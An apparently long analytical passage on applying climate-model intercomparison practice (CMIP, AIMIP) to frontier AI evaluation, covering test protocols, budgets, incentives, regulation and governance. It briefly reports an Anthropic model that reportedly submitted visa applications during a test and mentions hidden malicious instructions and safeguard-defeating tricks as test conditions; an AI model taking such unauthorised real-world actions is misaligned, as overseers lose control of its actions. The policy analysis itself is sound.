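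Unsurprisingly, models trained on the past struggled here. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, argue that AI models probably can't learn the response to unobserved conditions from observations alone. They also want forcings such as greenhouse gases to enter a model explicitly, so that scientists can vary each one separately. AIMIP's ban on carbon dioxide as an input rules that out. The ban applied to every model but seems to have hurt the Allen Institute's more than others, since a similar version that received carbon dioxide had captured the warming trend in an earlier experiment.

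The protocol also had gaps. An anonymous referee, in *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, asked for major revisions in August 2026. The Washington model had trained on data up to June 2016, which overlapped with part of its test period. The warmed-sea experiment also differed slightly between models. Maps of sea temperature have no values over land. Some groups filled the gap with a constant and left it unchanged when they warmed the seas, whereas the Washington group filled it with interpolated values and warmed those too. Most importantly, the models differed in so many ways that the results compare complete systems and can't show which design choice caused a difference. In October, on the journal's discussion page for *AIMIP Phase 1*, a second referee called the paper ready for publication.

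I would side with the first referee on causes, though the data have already proved useful to outsiders.

 

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) compared five of the AI models with five conventional ones in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*. They found differences that a table of each group's own scores could not have shown. The AI models produced milder extremes, and their monthly temperatures over land varied less from model to model, with a variance of 0.73 against 2.18 for the conventional models. With the seas 2 degrees warmer, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled to 1.42.

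### What a protocol for frontier models would have to fix

A frontier model has no sea surface temperatures to prescribe. A protocol would instead have to settle at least these points:

- **Model version.** Developers often update a model without changing its public name.
- **Prompts.** These include any standing instructions that the model receives before the task.
- **Tools.** A model that can run code may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong.
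- **Budget.** Testers can limit tokens, time, money or the number of steps.
- **Attempts.** The rules must cover how many answers a model may submit and whether it learns that an answer was wrong.
- **Safeguards.** Testers should leave them on to find out what the public can get from a product, and turn them off to find out what the underlying model can do.

Some researchers already specify their tests this closely. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, gave three models the same 700 tasks, with one try at each. The researchers fixed the prompt, the tools, how many blocks of code an agent could write, how much text it could keep in view, the randomness of its output and a time limit of 90 minutes. They also had a rule to rerun a task if the equipment failed.

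The unit of the budget matters too, much as the choice between emissions and concentrations does in CMIP. Models divide text into tokens differently, and developers charge different prices per token. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested agents on attacking and defending computer systems, therefore used cost as the main limit on each run. This suits a reader who wants to know what an attacker could do with $100. But if a developer cut its prices, its model would appear to improve.

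How much a larger token budget raises scores depends on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same basic agent software and much larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

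The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from just 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added about 15 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8 when it did not.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

Testers disagree about whether to run every model under identical settings or under the settings that bring out its best performance. With identical settings, nobody can attribute a performance gap to one developer's cleverer prompt or larger budget. But nominally identical settings can still suit one model better than another.

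*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 tasks at several levels of reasoning budget, which controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. At the low level, GPT-5.4 scored 57.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3%. At the high level, they scored 60.2% and 55.9%, so the gap shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. Both models had the same setting label in each comparison, and GPT-5.4 won both, but the two results give very different impressions of how far behind Gemini was.

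Best elicitation avoids this problem and fits the purpose of many safety tests. A low score under an unsuitable prompt could wrongly suggest that a model can't help somebody break into a power station. But with best elicitation, the score also depends on how hard somebody tried. A developer with more staff can search longer for good settings, and it may prefer not to find them when the test is about hacking.

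McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve. This would deal with the Claw-Eval problem, since readers could see the results at both ends of the range. They acknowledge that it would not guarantee any model's best performance, because their common software might still suit some models badly.

A protocol could require every developer to run the common settings at several budgets, then its own preferred settings up to the same maximum, and to disclose everything it changed. For dangerous abilities, an outside team should also try to elicit more from the model. The difference between the common run and the best run would show how much the standard settings lowered each model's performance. CMIP's piClim runs similarly measure a difference between models that remains even when they are given the same inputs.

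### One Earth and many AI models

Even with a perfect protocol, the two fields would still have a deeper difference, because climate models all represent one planet. Gregory and colleagues assume that the real climate has its own value of *a*, which nobody knows, while each model has a different one. The CMIP6 models give climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, so they cannot all be right about the Earth. Observations can help decide between them, and Zehrung and colleagues note that the IPCC used several lines of evidence to reach a range of 2 to 5 degrees.

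AI models are themselves the things under study. If one model solves 60% of a set of programming problems and another solves 40%, both scores can be exactly right. There is no true score that the two models are trying to estimate. An average of 50% would describe neither of them, and the gap between them is not uncertainty about some third thing. (Models that answer the same factual question are a different case, since their answers can be right or wrong about the world.)

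This is partly an advantage. A climate simulation is indirect evidence about the Earth, whereas a transcript is a direct record of the AI model's behaviour. Testers can also check many individual answers, for example by seeing whether a program passes its tests. But no observation can determine how much a failure in medicine should count against a success in mathematics. Records of how people use a model could show whether its test results predict its behaviour, but each model would need its own records.

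The difference matters less for the idealised experiments in the DECK. Nobody has observed a planet whose carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled, and Henn and colleagues say their runs with uniformly warmed seas have no definitive ground truth either. Scientists can still use these runs to learn how each model responds, because F and a are properties of the model whether or not they match the Earth.

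Testers can make the same kind of comparison with AI models by running each one with and without a single change, such as a larger budget or a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and comparing the effect across models. McFadyen and colleagues did something close to this when they calculated how many points each model was still gaining per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the run. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, so the test ended before they reached their limits.

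Testers can also compare successive versions of one model under the same protocol, or different developers' models on tasks whose answers a program can check. In each case the score reflects the model together with its prompts, tools and budget, just as AIMIP's results reflect complete systems. Attributing a difference in scores to the model alone would require further runs in which only the model changes.

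## Why modelling centres volunteer, and whether AI developers would

CMIP cannot make a modelling centre take part. Before each phase the organisers ask the centres whether they want another one, and Durack and colleagues write that the project would end if the centres stopped thinking it worth the effort. So far the centres have kept saying yes, though the work takes staff and computer time they could spend on their own research.

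### What a centre gets for its trouble

Free computer time at Livermore was one reason modelling centres joined AMIP. Durack and colleagues say it drew in 12 groups, more than a third of those that eventually took part. Centres now have to find their own computing, so this can't explain why they still volunteer.

A more lasting benefit is free scrutiny. Outside teams set up 26 projects to analyse the first AMIP runs, each on its own topic, and today people outside the centres do most of the analysis of CMIP output. An American government scientist told E&E News that a model withdrawn from CMIP would suffer without this scrutiny (Harvey, 2026, *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*). Only contributors get this benefit, because nobody can look for faults in output that a centre has not released. Scrutiny is a weaker reason to run the less popular experiments, because most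 downloads of CMIP6 output were of a small number of experiments, and a centre that ran one of the others could expect few people to study the results.

Centres also want their models to appear in the studies that the IPCC cites. This can't be their only reason for volunteering either. Durack and colleagues note that planning for CMIP6 began in 2013, before anyone knew whether the IPCC would write a sixth report.

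Taking part helps a centre argue for its budget. John Dunne, who co-chairs the CMIP panel and works at a US government modelling laboratory, told Harvey that soldiers, army engineers and insurance experts visit the laboratory, and that their interest makes a strong case for the usefulness of CMIP data. The American centres have still had their funding cut recently.

Contributors also have some influence over the design. In CMIP5 they felt obliged to run every experiment, and after they complained, the organisers made nearly all of CMIP6 optional. The compulsory part adds less work than it appears to, because centres typically run the DECK experiments anyway while they develop a model. Much of the extra work is in preparing the output for other people.

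### One petabyte for fifteen

Harvey gives a simpler reason for taking part, which is access to shared data. American groups contributed about 1 petabyte to CMIP6 and gained access to about 15 petabytes in return.

Anyone may download CMIP6 data under licences that require at most a credit to the source. If the American groups had contributed nothing, American scientists could still have downloaded the same 15 petabytes from the other groups. The figure fairly measures what CMIP is worth to the United States, but it doesn't explain why the United States should pay for a share of it.

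If every centre reasoned like this, there would be no archive, but with around 50 groups in CMIP6, a single centre could leave without much effect on the rest. Paul Durack, lead author of the project's history, told Harvey that if the United States does not switch on its computers for CMIP7, the data will never reside there, which will hamper anyone who wants a large pool of data for AI tools. But a country could get that benefit by storing the archive without running any experiments. Contributing is better explained by the benefits that a centre can get only by doing so, such as scrutiny of its own model.

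### Who pays and who gets the credit

Volunteering is harder because of the mismatch Dunne and colleagues describe between who does the work and who gets the credit. A modeller might spend months preparing simulations, only for someone they have never met to publish the first paper on them. John Dunne told Harvey that the project takes far more work than anyone could do in their spare time.

The centres also have no dependable funding for CMIP. Each relies on national funding tied to its country's priorities, so participation is ad hoc. Dunne and colleagues think this has kept the quality of the research high but makes it hard to provide climate information continuously.

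Climate centres can accept paying for runs that outsiders use because governments fund them to do research, and their own scientists use the archive too. A company would have less reason to accept this, since it would be paying for runs so that outsiders could write papers and rivals could read the transcripts.

### What an AI developer stands to lose and gain

Several of the centres' reasons for volunteering would matter little to a frontier AI developer. Google does not need free computer time, and companies with millions of users already hear about many of their models' faults.

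Poor results also have different consequences for modelling centres and AI developers. If analysts find that a climate model produces too much rain in the tropics, the centre can try to correct the next version, and it loses no customers. An AI developer sells its model, and a business choosing between two coding assistants may look at a published ranking. It's hard to say how much revenue depends on rankings, since buyers also compare prices and try the products themselves.

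Trade secrets are another concern. In June 2026 Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data sharing in a federal bill could put them at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection is stronger against an auditor inside the company than against sharing only a model's outputs. But a rival could still use transcripts to learn how a model approaches difficult tasks, or to train its own model.

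Developers' lawyers would probably worry more about recorded failures. Suppose a transcript published in March shows a model recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, and in June a customer is harmed by following similar advice. The customer's lawyer can argue that the developer knew about the problem. A developer that tests in private may have similar records, which a court can order it to hand over, but the lawyer first has to suspect that they exist. If the developer is publicly traded, investors could make much the same argument about executives who had called the model safe.

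Rivals who agree on what to test and when to publish may also need antitrust advice. Congress could reduce that cost. An existing law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Developers could still benefit from shared evaluation. Customers have more reason to trust a score if the developer's rivals had to follow the same rules. Developers could also learn from each other's failures, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others.

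Influence is the motive that carries over best from climate science. Developers already try to shape the rules they will have to follow. Anthropic, for example, circulated a draft federal AI bill among lawmakers in 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and that the company's business interests had won. A developer could join a shared evaluation for the same reason and then press for an easy protocol.

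### A game with two developers

Whether joining pays depends partly on what rivals do. Imagine two developers, A and B, who each decide whether to join a shared evaluation with an open archive. The payoffs here are invented, in millions of dollars:

- Joining costs a developer 6 in staff time and legal risk.
- If both join, each gains 10 from customers' trust and from what it learns.
- A developer that joins alone gains only 3, because customers have nothing to compare its results with.
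- A developer that stays out while its rival joins gains 5, by reading the rival's transcripts and quoting its failures to customers.

The table subtracts the cost of joining and gives A's payoff first.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | −3, 5 |
| **A stays out** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither developer would want to change on its own. The only equilibrium here is for both to stay out. A does better by staying out whether B joins (5 against 4) or not (0 against −3), and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although both would do better if both joined.

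The open archive is part of the problem, because developers who stay out can use the results too. If the organisers gave participants the results a year before everybody else, the gain from staying out might fall from 5 to 2. Both developers joining would then be an equilibrium, since each would get 4 by joining and only 2 by staying out. Both staying out would also remain an equilibrium, so each developer would want to be sure the other was joining before it committed.

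Repeating the evaluation also gives developers a reason to join. Suppose it runs with every new generation of models, and each developer joins until the other stays out once, then never joins again. A developer that stays out then gets 1 more in that round and 4 less in every later one. Joining is the better choice if the chance of a further round is always at least one in five. The threat to stop joining is more credible among a handful of companies than among CMIP's 50 or so groups, because one departure could ruin the comparison.

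A large buyer could get both developers to join even in a single round. Suppose a health service moves business worth 4 from a developer that stays out to a rival that joins, and moves nothing if both make the same choice. A developer that joins alone now gets −3 + 4 = 1, and the one that stays out gets 5 − 4 = 1. Joining is better for each developer whether the other joins (4 against 1) or stays out (1 against 0), so both join. The business has to be worth more than 3 for joining to be better in both cases. If it is worth 2, both joining and both staying out are equilibria.

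A law that fined each absent developer 4 would have the same effect. Developers respond to the fine they expect, so if the regulator catches only half of those absent, the expected fine falls to 2 and both outcomes are possible again.

So far the two developers are alike. Now suppose everyone expects A to do better in the tests and to take 5 in sales from B as a result. If both join, A gets 9 and B gets −1. B would rather stay out and pay the fine of 4, which leaves it with 5 − 4 = 1. B would join only if the fine were more than 6. A voluntary evaluation is therefore likely to miss the models that would do worst in it. This is much less of a problem for CMIP, because a centre with a poor model does not lose sales to a centre with a better one.

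### Volunteering under pressure

American developers have volunteered for outside checks, but under strong government pressure. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

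The companies agreed these dates with a White House task force that had started work in October by telling developers to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026) traces the task force's first action to an Anthropic model that, according to a State Department spokesman, had submitted visa applications during a test.

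Government reviews of AI models before release are also officially voluntary. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only once the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress treats this as government approval in practice. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for such reviews were opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). A climate modelling centre has an easier decision because it can read the whole protocol before agreeing to take part.

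### Laws that compel evaluation

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools". Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

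The phrase "standardised protocols" comes close to describing what CMIP does, but the Act contains no protocol, and developers must give their detailed reports to the Commission, not to a public archive.

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety, according to Roll Call. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, their own written plans for managing their models' risks. Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

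| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Supporters of legal requirements distrust voluntary promises because companies can withdraw them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and many other organisations argued in a letter to the Senate that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (quoted in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety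 Legislation*, 2026). In the game, a developer that expects to do badly needs a strong push to take part, which supports their case on one point.

Compulsion has weaknesses too, including delay. Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act to the other two proposals but point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, whereas the deadlines the companies gave the White House task force were only weeks away.

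Another weakness is limited testing capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the requirement for government assessment in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has real force only if CAISI, the American testing agency, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

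Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, takes the opposite view on who should test. He argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better. He may be right about the speed, but verifiers who compete for developers' business may be tempted to go easy on them, so much would depend on the regulator's willingness to take away a licence. Nobody could compare results from two verifiers that used different methods, either.

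A law can require AI developers to report on their models without creating a shared evaluation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, an early version described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), would have made developers publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers could have left out trade secrets and security-related details. The result would have been a set of separate reports, much like the uncoordinated model runs that climate scientists had to work with before AMIP.

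As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three current proposals would make developers run the same experiment and release the output. Without writing a protocol into law, Congress could encourage this by letting a developer meet part of its legal duty through a shared evaluation. In the game, if that spared each participant 4 units of work the law already required, the net burden of joining would fall from 6 to 2. A developer would then gain by joining even if its rival stayed out.

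## Who decides on the experiments

Although taking part is voluntary, CMIP's organisers decide which experiments belong to the project. Most of these organisers are volunteers from the centres and other research institutes.

### The committees

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is at the top. The World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO's ocean commission and the International Science Council sponsor it, and it has no climate model of its own. In April 1997 climate scientists created the Working Group on Coupled Modelling (WGCM) within the programme, because the comparison of coupled models had grown enough to need its own group. Its members represented the contributing centres, according to Durack and colleagues, and had to approve each new phase of CMIP.

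One of the two smaller committees under WGCM, the CMIP Panel, is responsible for the science and designs the experiments. Eyring, Bony and five colleagues set out the plan for the sixth phase in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (2016). The seven of them made up the panel at the time and worked in the United States, Germany, France and Britain, mostly at institutions that build climate models.

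The Infrastructure Panel (WIP) sets the technical standards for CMIP's output. The modelling groups backed it unanimously in October 2013, and it started work in 2014. *WIP Terms of Reference* (Durack and Mizielinski, 2024) gives its rules. Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority with at least three-quarters of the voting members taking part. They serve for four years, with up to two extensions of two years each. They must disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of any matter where they have one, unless the co-chairs agree otherwise.

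CMIP used to be less strict about how long panel members could serve. According to its list of panel members, Gerald Meehl and Ronald Stouffer both sat on the CMIP Panel from 1995 to 2020, and one or the other chaired it until 2013.

CMIP has had a project office with full-time staff only since 2020. The European Space Agency hosts the office in Oxfordshire, according to ESA's *What is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project?*. The staff document decisions and coordinate temporary task teams. Dunne and colleagues report that seven such teams, each with about a dozen people, helped to plan CMIP7.

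### The move to ESMO

WCRP recently moved the oversight of CMIP to Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO), a WCRP division that began work in 2023. Both panels now answer to ESMO. The old arrangement was still operating in 2024, when the CMIP Panel proposed the design of CMIP7 and WGCM endorsed it in the same week, according to DKRZ (2024), the German computing centre that hosts ESMO's office.

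By 2026, WCRP's *Earth System Modelling & Observations* listed CMIP and the Infrastructure Panel separately from WGCM, which ESMO had relaunched with new members. WGCM now focuses on how scientists develop and evaluate coupled models. Its members are unpaid, and WCRP recruits them through open calls.

In March 2026 ESMO's office also launched the WGCM Forum at a CMIP workshop in Kyoto. About 40 people came to the first session, according to DKRZ (2026), and the organisers expect the Forum to meet every year. It should let more centres take part in discussions, but it is for exchanging ideas, so it does not obviously replace the say centres had when their representatives in WGCM approved CMIP's plans.

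### How an experiment got into CMIP6

In April 2014 the CMIP Panel invited scientists to propose MIPs for the sixth phase, CMIP6. In that phase, a MIP was a set of experiments on one subject, such as volcanic eruptions or ice sheets. Reviewers from across WCRP looked for gaps and overlaps, and the proposers revised their plans. In summer 2015 the panel judged the revised proposals against ten criteria it had agreed with representatives of the modelling groups and the MIPs. It initially endorsed 21 MIPs.

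Each MIP had to rank its experiments in tiers, with the most important in Tier 1. The panel would endorse a MIP only if about eight modelling groups promised to run all of its Tier 1 experiments and supply the output needed to answer at least one of its scientific questions. The table gives the main rules and the problem each helps to prevent.

| Rule | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| About eight groups commit in advance | Too few models to compare |
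| More than one group has already run each Tier 1 experiment, unless it closely resembles an established one | Many centres discover the same design fault at once |
| The proposers submit a plan for analysing the output | Centres produce data that nobody uses |
| Experiments do not overlap with others in CMIP6 | Centres do the same work twice |
| The MIP connects to the DECK and historical runs | Analysts cannot relate a result to the model's normal behaviour |
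| The MIP publishes its design | Centres interpret the instructions differently |

Each centre had to do the baseline runs, but could join as many MIPs as it liked, or none. If it joined one, it had to provide results from all of that MIP's Tier 1 experiments, according to CMIP's guidance for modellers. This stopped a centre from submitting only the experiments that suited its model.

The rules protected the centres by letting any of them decline an experiment and by keeping out of CMIP any experiment that nearly all of them declined. In practice, every MIP the panel endorsed had at least ten interested groups. Requiring a minimum level of support may have discouraged weak proposals, but it did not limit the total, because the panel could approve any number of MIPs that each had enough support. As a result, CMIP6 grew to 322 experiments.

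For CMIP7, the panel has picked individual experiments from the MIPs instead of endorsing whole MIPs as it did before. These experiments form the Assessment Fast Track, a short list meant to be ready for the next IPCC report. They are optional too, and the MIPs can run their other experiments on their own schedules.

### Who has little say

Most contributing institutions are in North America, Europe and parts of Asia. The eight-group rule made this imbalance matter more. If scientists in West Africa wanted an experiment useful mainly to their region, they had to persuade eight modelling groups, most or all of them on other continents.

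Participants at the Kyoto workshop said that the priorities of richer countries often shape research agendas, and that researchers from the Global South often supply data instead of leading projects (CMIP, 2026). They blamed slow visas, scarce funding and poor access to supercomputers, among other things.

The committees show the same pattern. According to CMIP's *WCRP ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, none of the panel's members in September 2025 worked at an institution in Africa, Asia or Latin America. There has been some progress elsewhere. Dunne and colleagues' paper on the design of CMIP7 has 19 authors, including one in Benin and one in Mexico. WCRP (2025) counted 184 members from 36 countries in CMIP's network for early-career researchers. But belonging to a network gives researchers much less influence than a vote on a panel. Dunne (2026), in *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project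 (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, still listed "increasing inequity" among the project's challenges.

People who use the results but don't build models also have less influence than the centres. Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, argues that CMIP has gained great economic and political importance without matching accountability or transparency, though he alleges no wrongdoing. His complaint about transparency is weaker now that the two panels publish a log of the proposals they accept and reject. He has a better case on accountability, because the panels answer to other scientists within WCRP, not to the public their choices affect.

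### Who could do this for AI

No existing body has the position in AI that WCRP has in climate modelling. There are at least five kinds of candidate, and the table gives a rough judgement of each. "Access" means the ability to get a developer's current models tested under a common protocol.

| Convener | Neutrality | Technical competence | Access | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Weak | Strong | Strong for members' models | While members find it useful |
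| Standards organisation | Fairly strong | Better at drafting than at testing | Weak | Strong |
| Network of government institutes | Mixed | Strong in some institutes | Fairly strong | Depends on governments |
| Scientific union | Strong | Broad, with less frontier experience | Weak | Strong |
| Independent non-profit | Depends on its funders | Can be strong | By permission | Depends on its funders |

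An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum or the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could start choosing experiments soonest. But outsiders would have good reason to doubt a test if only the companies being tested had chosen it.

Standards organisations have long experience of getting rivals to agree. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission since 2017. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, which is longer than most AI models stay current. Such an organisation could define the format of a transcript, but it would struggle to keep a list of tests up to date.

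The network of government institutes has already run joint tests, and some members have had access to unreleased models. The network is independent of the developers but not of national interests. China was not a founding member, and a Chinese developer might well refuse to let its competitors' governments choose the tests.

A scientific union would look most like WCRP, but the two would be only partly alike, because many of the scientists on CMIP's committees work at the centres that run the models. A union of university scientists could write good tests for AI, but it could not commit a company to run them.

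A non-profit can hire people who know how to test frontier models, and it can change its tests quickly. MLCommons has shown with its safety benchmark that a non-profit can get developers to help write common rules. But a non-profit's funding is insecure, because developers who pay for it can threaten to stop, and grants run out.

No candidate is strong on all four counts, so it makes sense to split the work, as CMIP does. A non-profit could handle day-to-day operations, and a panel nominated by scientific bodies could choose the tests. Government institutes could handle tests whose results are too dangerous to publish. Not all of this would need to be in place at the start, since CMIP ran for 25 years before it had its project office.

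### Competition law

Modelling centres can discuss their plans without much fear of a lawsuit, because they do not usually sell their models. Rival AI developers have to be more careful, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar ban.

Agreeing on the prompts and budget for a test carries little risk in itself. Agreeing that nobody will launch a model until everyone has finished testing would be riskier, since developers compete partly on launch dates. Sharing information about unreleased models' abilities or future prices could also be risky. Developers could reduce the risk by sending confidential plans only to the convener, testing models that are already on sale and making their own release decisions.

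In the United States, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must weigh the benefits of an organisation's standards work against the harm to competition. If the organisation has notified the government of the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not the usual three times that amount. To qualify, the organisation must have open and balanced procedures. But the Act does not protect the companies that take part, so an AI developer's lawyers would still have reason to worry.

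*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* shows how companies can influence a shared standard by recruiting voters. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court rejected the steel company's defence that recruiting the voters was protected political lobbying.

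### When the tested parties choose the tests

The steel companies had captured the vote, meaning they used a process intended for the general good to serve themselves. Scientists from the modelling centres choose the experiments for their own models, so CMIP might look captured from the start. This does less harm than it might seem to, because a centre has few sales to protect and outsiders can use the open archive to look for faults that the panel never thought of.

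AI developers would have more to gain than climate modelling groups from capturing the process that chooses the tests. Competition would provide some protection, because each developer would object to a test that favoured a rival. But none would have a reason to object to a test that was too easy for everyone, or to insist on one that embarrassed them all.

Even a limited veto could make the results misleading. Suppose five developers start with ten proposed tests, and each may remove the one on which it expects to do worst. If they choose different tests, half the list is removed, including every developer's weakest subject. The published results would be accurate but would make all five models look better than they are.

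The Infrastructure Panel's rule on conflicts of interest would be hard to copy. An AI convener that applied it strictly would have to exclude developers' staff from nearly every decision about tests, and would lose the people who know the models best. A better rule would let developers comment publicly on whether a test is clear, fair and affordable, but leave the final choice to people with no financial interest in the results. The convener could also keep some tests secret until the developers commit to taking part.

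### Eight groups in a field of five

A MIP needed the support of eight of CMIP6's 49 modelling groups, or about 16%. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier AI developers, and a looser definition might give ten. With five developers, no test could win eight supporters. The next table shows how many developers would have to refuse before a test failed under different minimums.

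| Groups in the field | Minimum support | Share of the field | Refusals that block a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 (CMIP6) | 8 | 16% | 42 |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 5 |

If the minimum stays at eight supporters, three developers out of ten can block any test they dislike. If it shrinks in proportion to the field, one or two supporters are enough, which leaves little or nothing to compare. In CMIP6, the rule both ensured that there were enough models and gave the centres a collective veto. No number works well in a small field, because a minimum high enough for a useful comparison also lets a few developers block a test.

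Optional participation has a similar problem when there are few developers. Suppose each developer independently joins each test with a probability of one half. With 49 developers, at least eight are almost certain to take part. With five, there is an even chance that fewer than three will, and all five will take part in only one test out of 32 on average. Actual participation would probably be worse, since developers would tend to skip the tests they expected to fail.

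An AI exercise would therefore need a larger compulsory core than CMIP's and fewer optional tests. When considering a test, the convener could ask how many regulators, customers or researchers have committed to using the results, instead of how many developers support it. Developers could still refuse an optional test, but the convener should publish each refusal next to the other developers' results.

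## Comparing models from their outputs alone

Once developers have agreed on a test, they still have to decide how much of their models outsiders may see. CMIP requires a modelling centre to publish its simulation output and describe its model, but not to release its code. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States lets anyone download the code of its community model, while Britain's Met Office has long limited the code of its Unified Model to licence holders. Both can join CMIP on the same terms.

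Output-only sharing means releasing what a model produces under a protocol while keeping the model itself private. AI developers would probably find this the easiest part of CMIP to accept, because they could take part without giving away the product they sell. It is less clear how much outsiders could learn from the outputs alone.

### Levels of access

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The table compares output-only sharing with other kinds of access to a model.

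| Access | What outsiders get | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only sharing | Records of agreed runs | Recheck scores and look for unexpected patterns |
| Use of the product | A way to send new requests | Run their own tests until the developer changes or withdraws the model |
| Open code | The program | Read how it works |
| Open weights | The trained AI model | Run it, retrain it and examine its internal workings |
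| Supervised access | Confidential data, staff or unreleased models | Investigate in depth, but publish only what the terms allow |

Open code is much more useful in climate science than in AI. Someone reading a climate model's code can find the formula for clouds, but the code that runs an AI model shows little about how the model will behave, because nearly everything the model has learned is in its weights.

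### The black-box criticism of CMIP

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues based their complaint about black boxes on 280 papers that used CMIP5 results, published in six leading climate journals between 2012 and 2018. They sorted the papers by main aim: 125 explored future climate change, 86 compared simulations with observations, and 98 interpreted the models' results, with some papers counted more than once.

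None of the 98 papers on interpretation examined the details of the parameterizations, the formulas that represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid, though these are the papers most likely to look inside the models. One study of why models disagree about future rainfall in the tropics, for example, looked for correlations between rainfall, sea surface temperature and other outputs, but left out the formulas that each model uses to produce rain.

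People who build a model can learn how it behaves by changing one parameter and running it again. This knowledge takes years to acquire and usually stays within one team. An analyst who downloads output from 40 models can't acquire it for all of them, so the people who find a fault often can't explain it.

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg offer a more pessimistic explanation. They argue that the parts of a climate model interact so strongly that nobody can judge one part separately from the rest. If so, opening the code would not help analysts much. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues disagree because scientists who experiment with a single model learn why it behaves as it does. They blame the way CMIP uses the models more than the models themselves. They also found a few exceptions, including comparisons of the code that calculates radiation.

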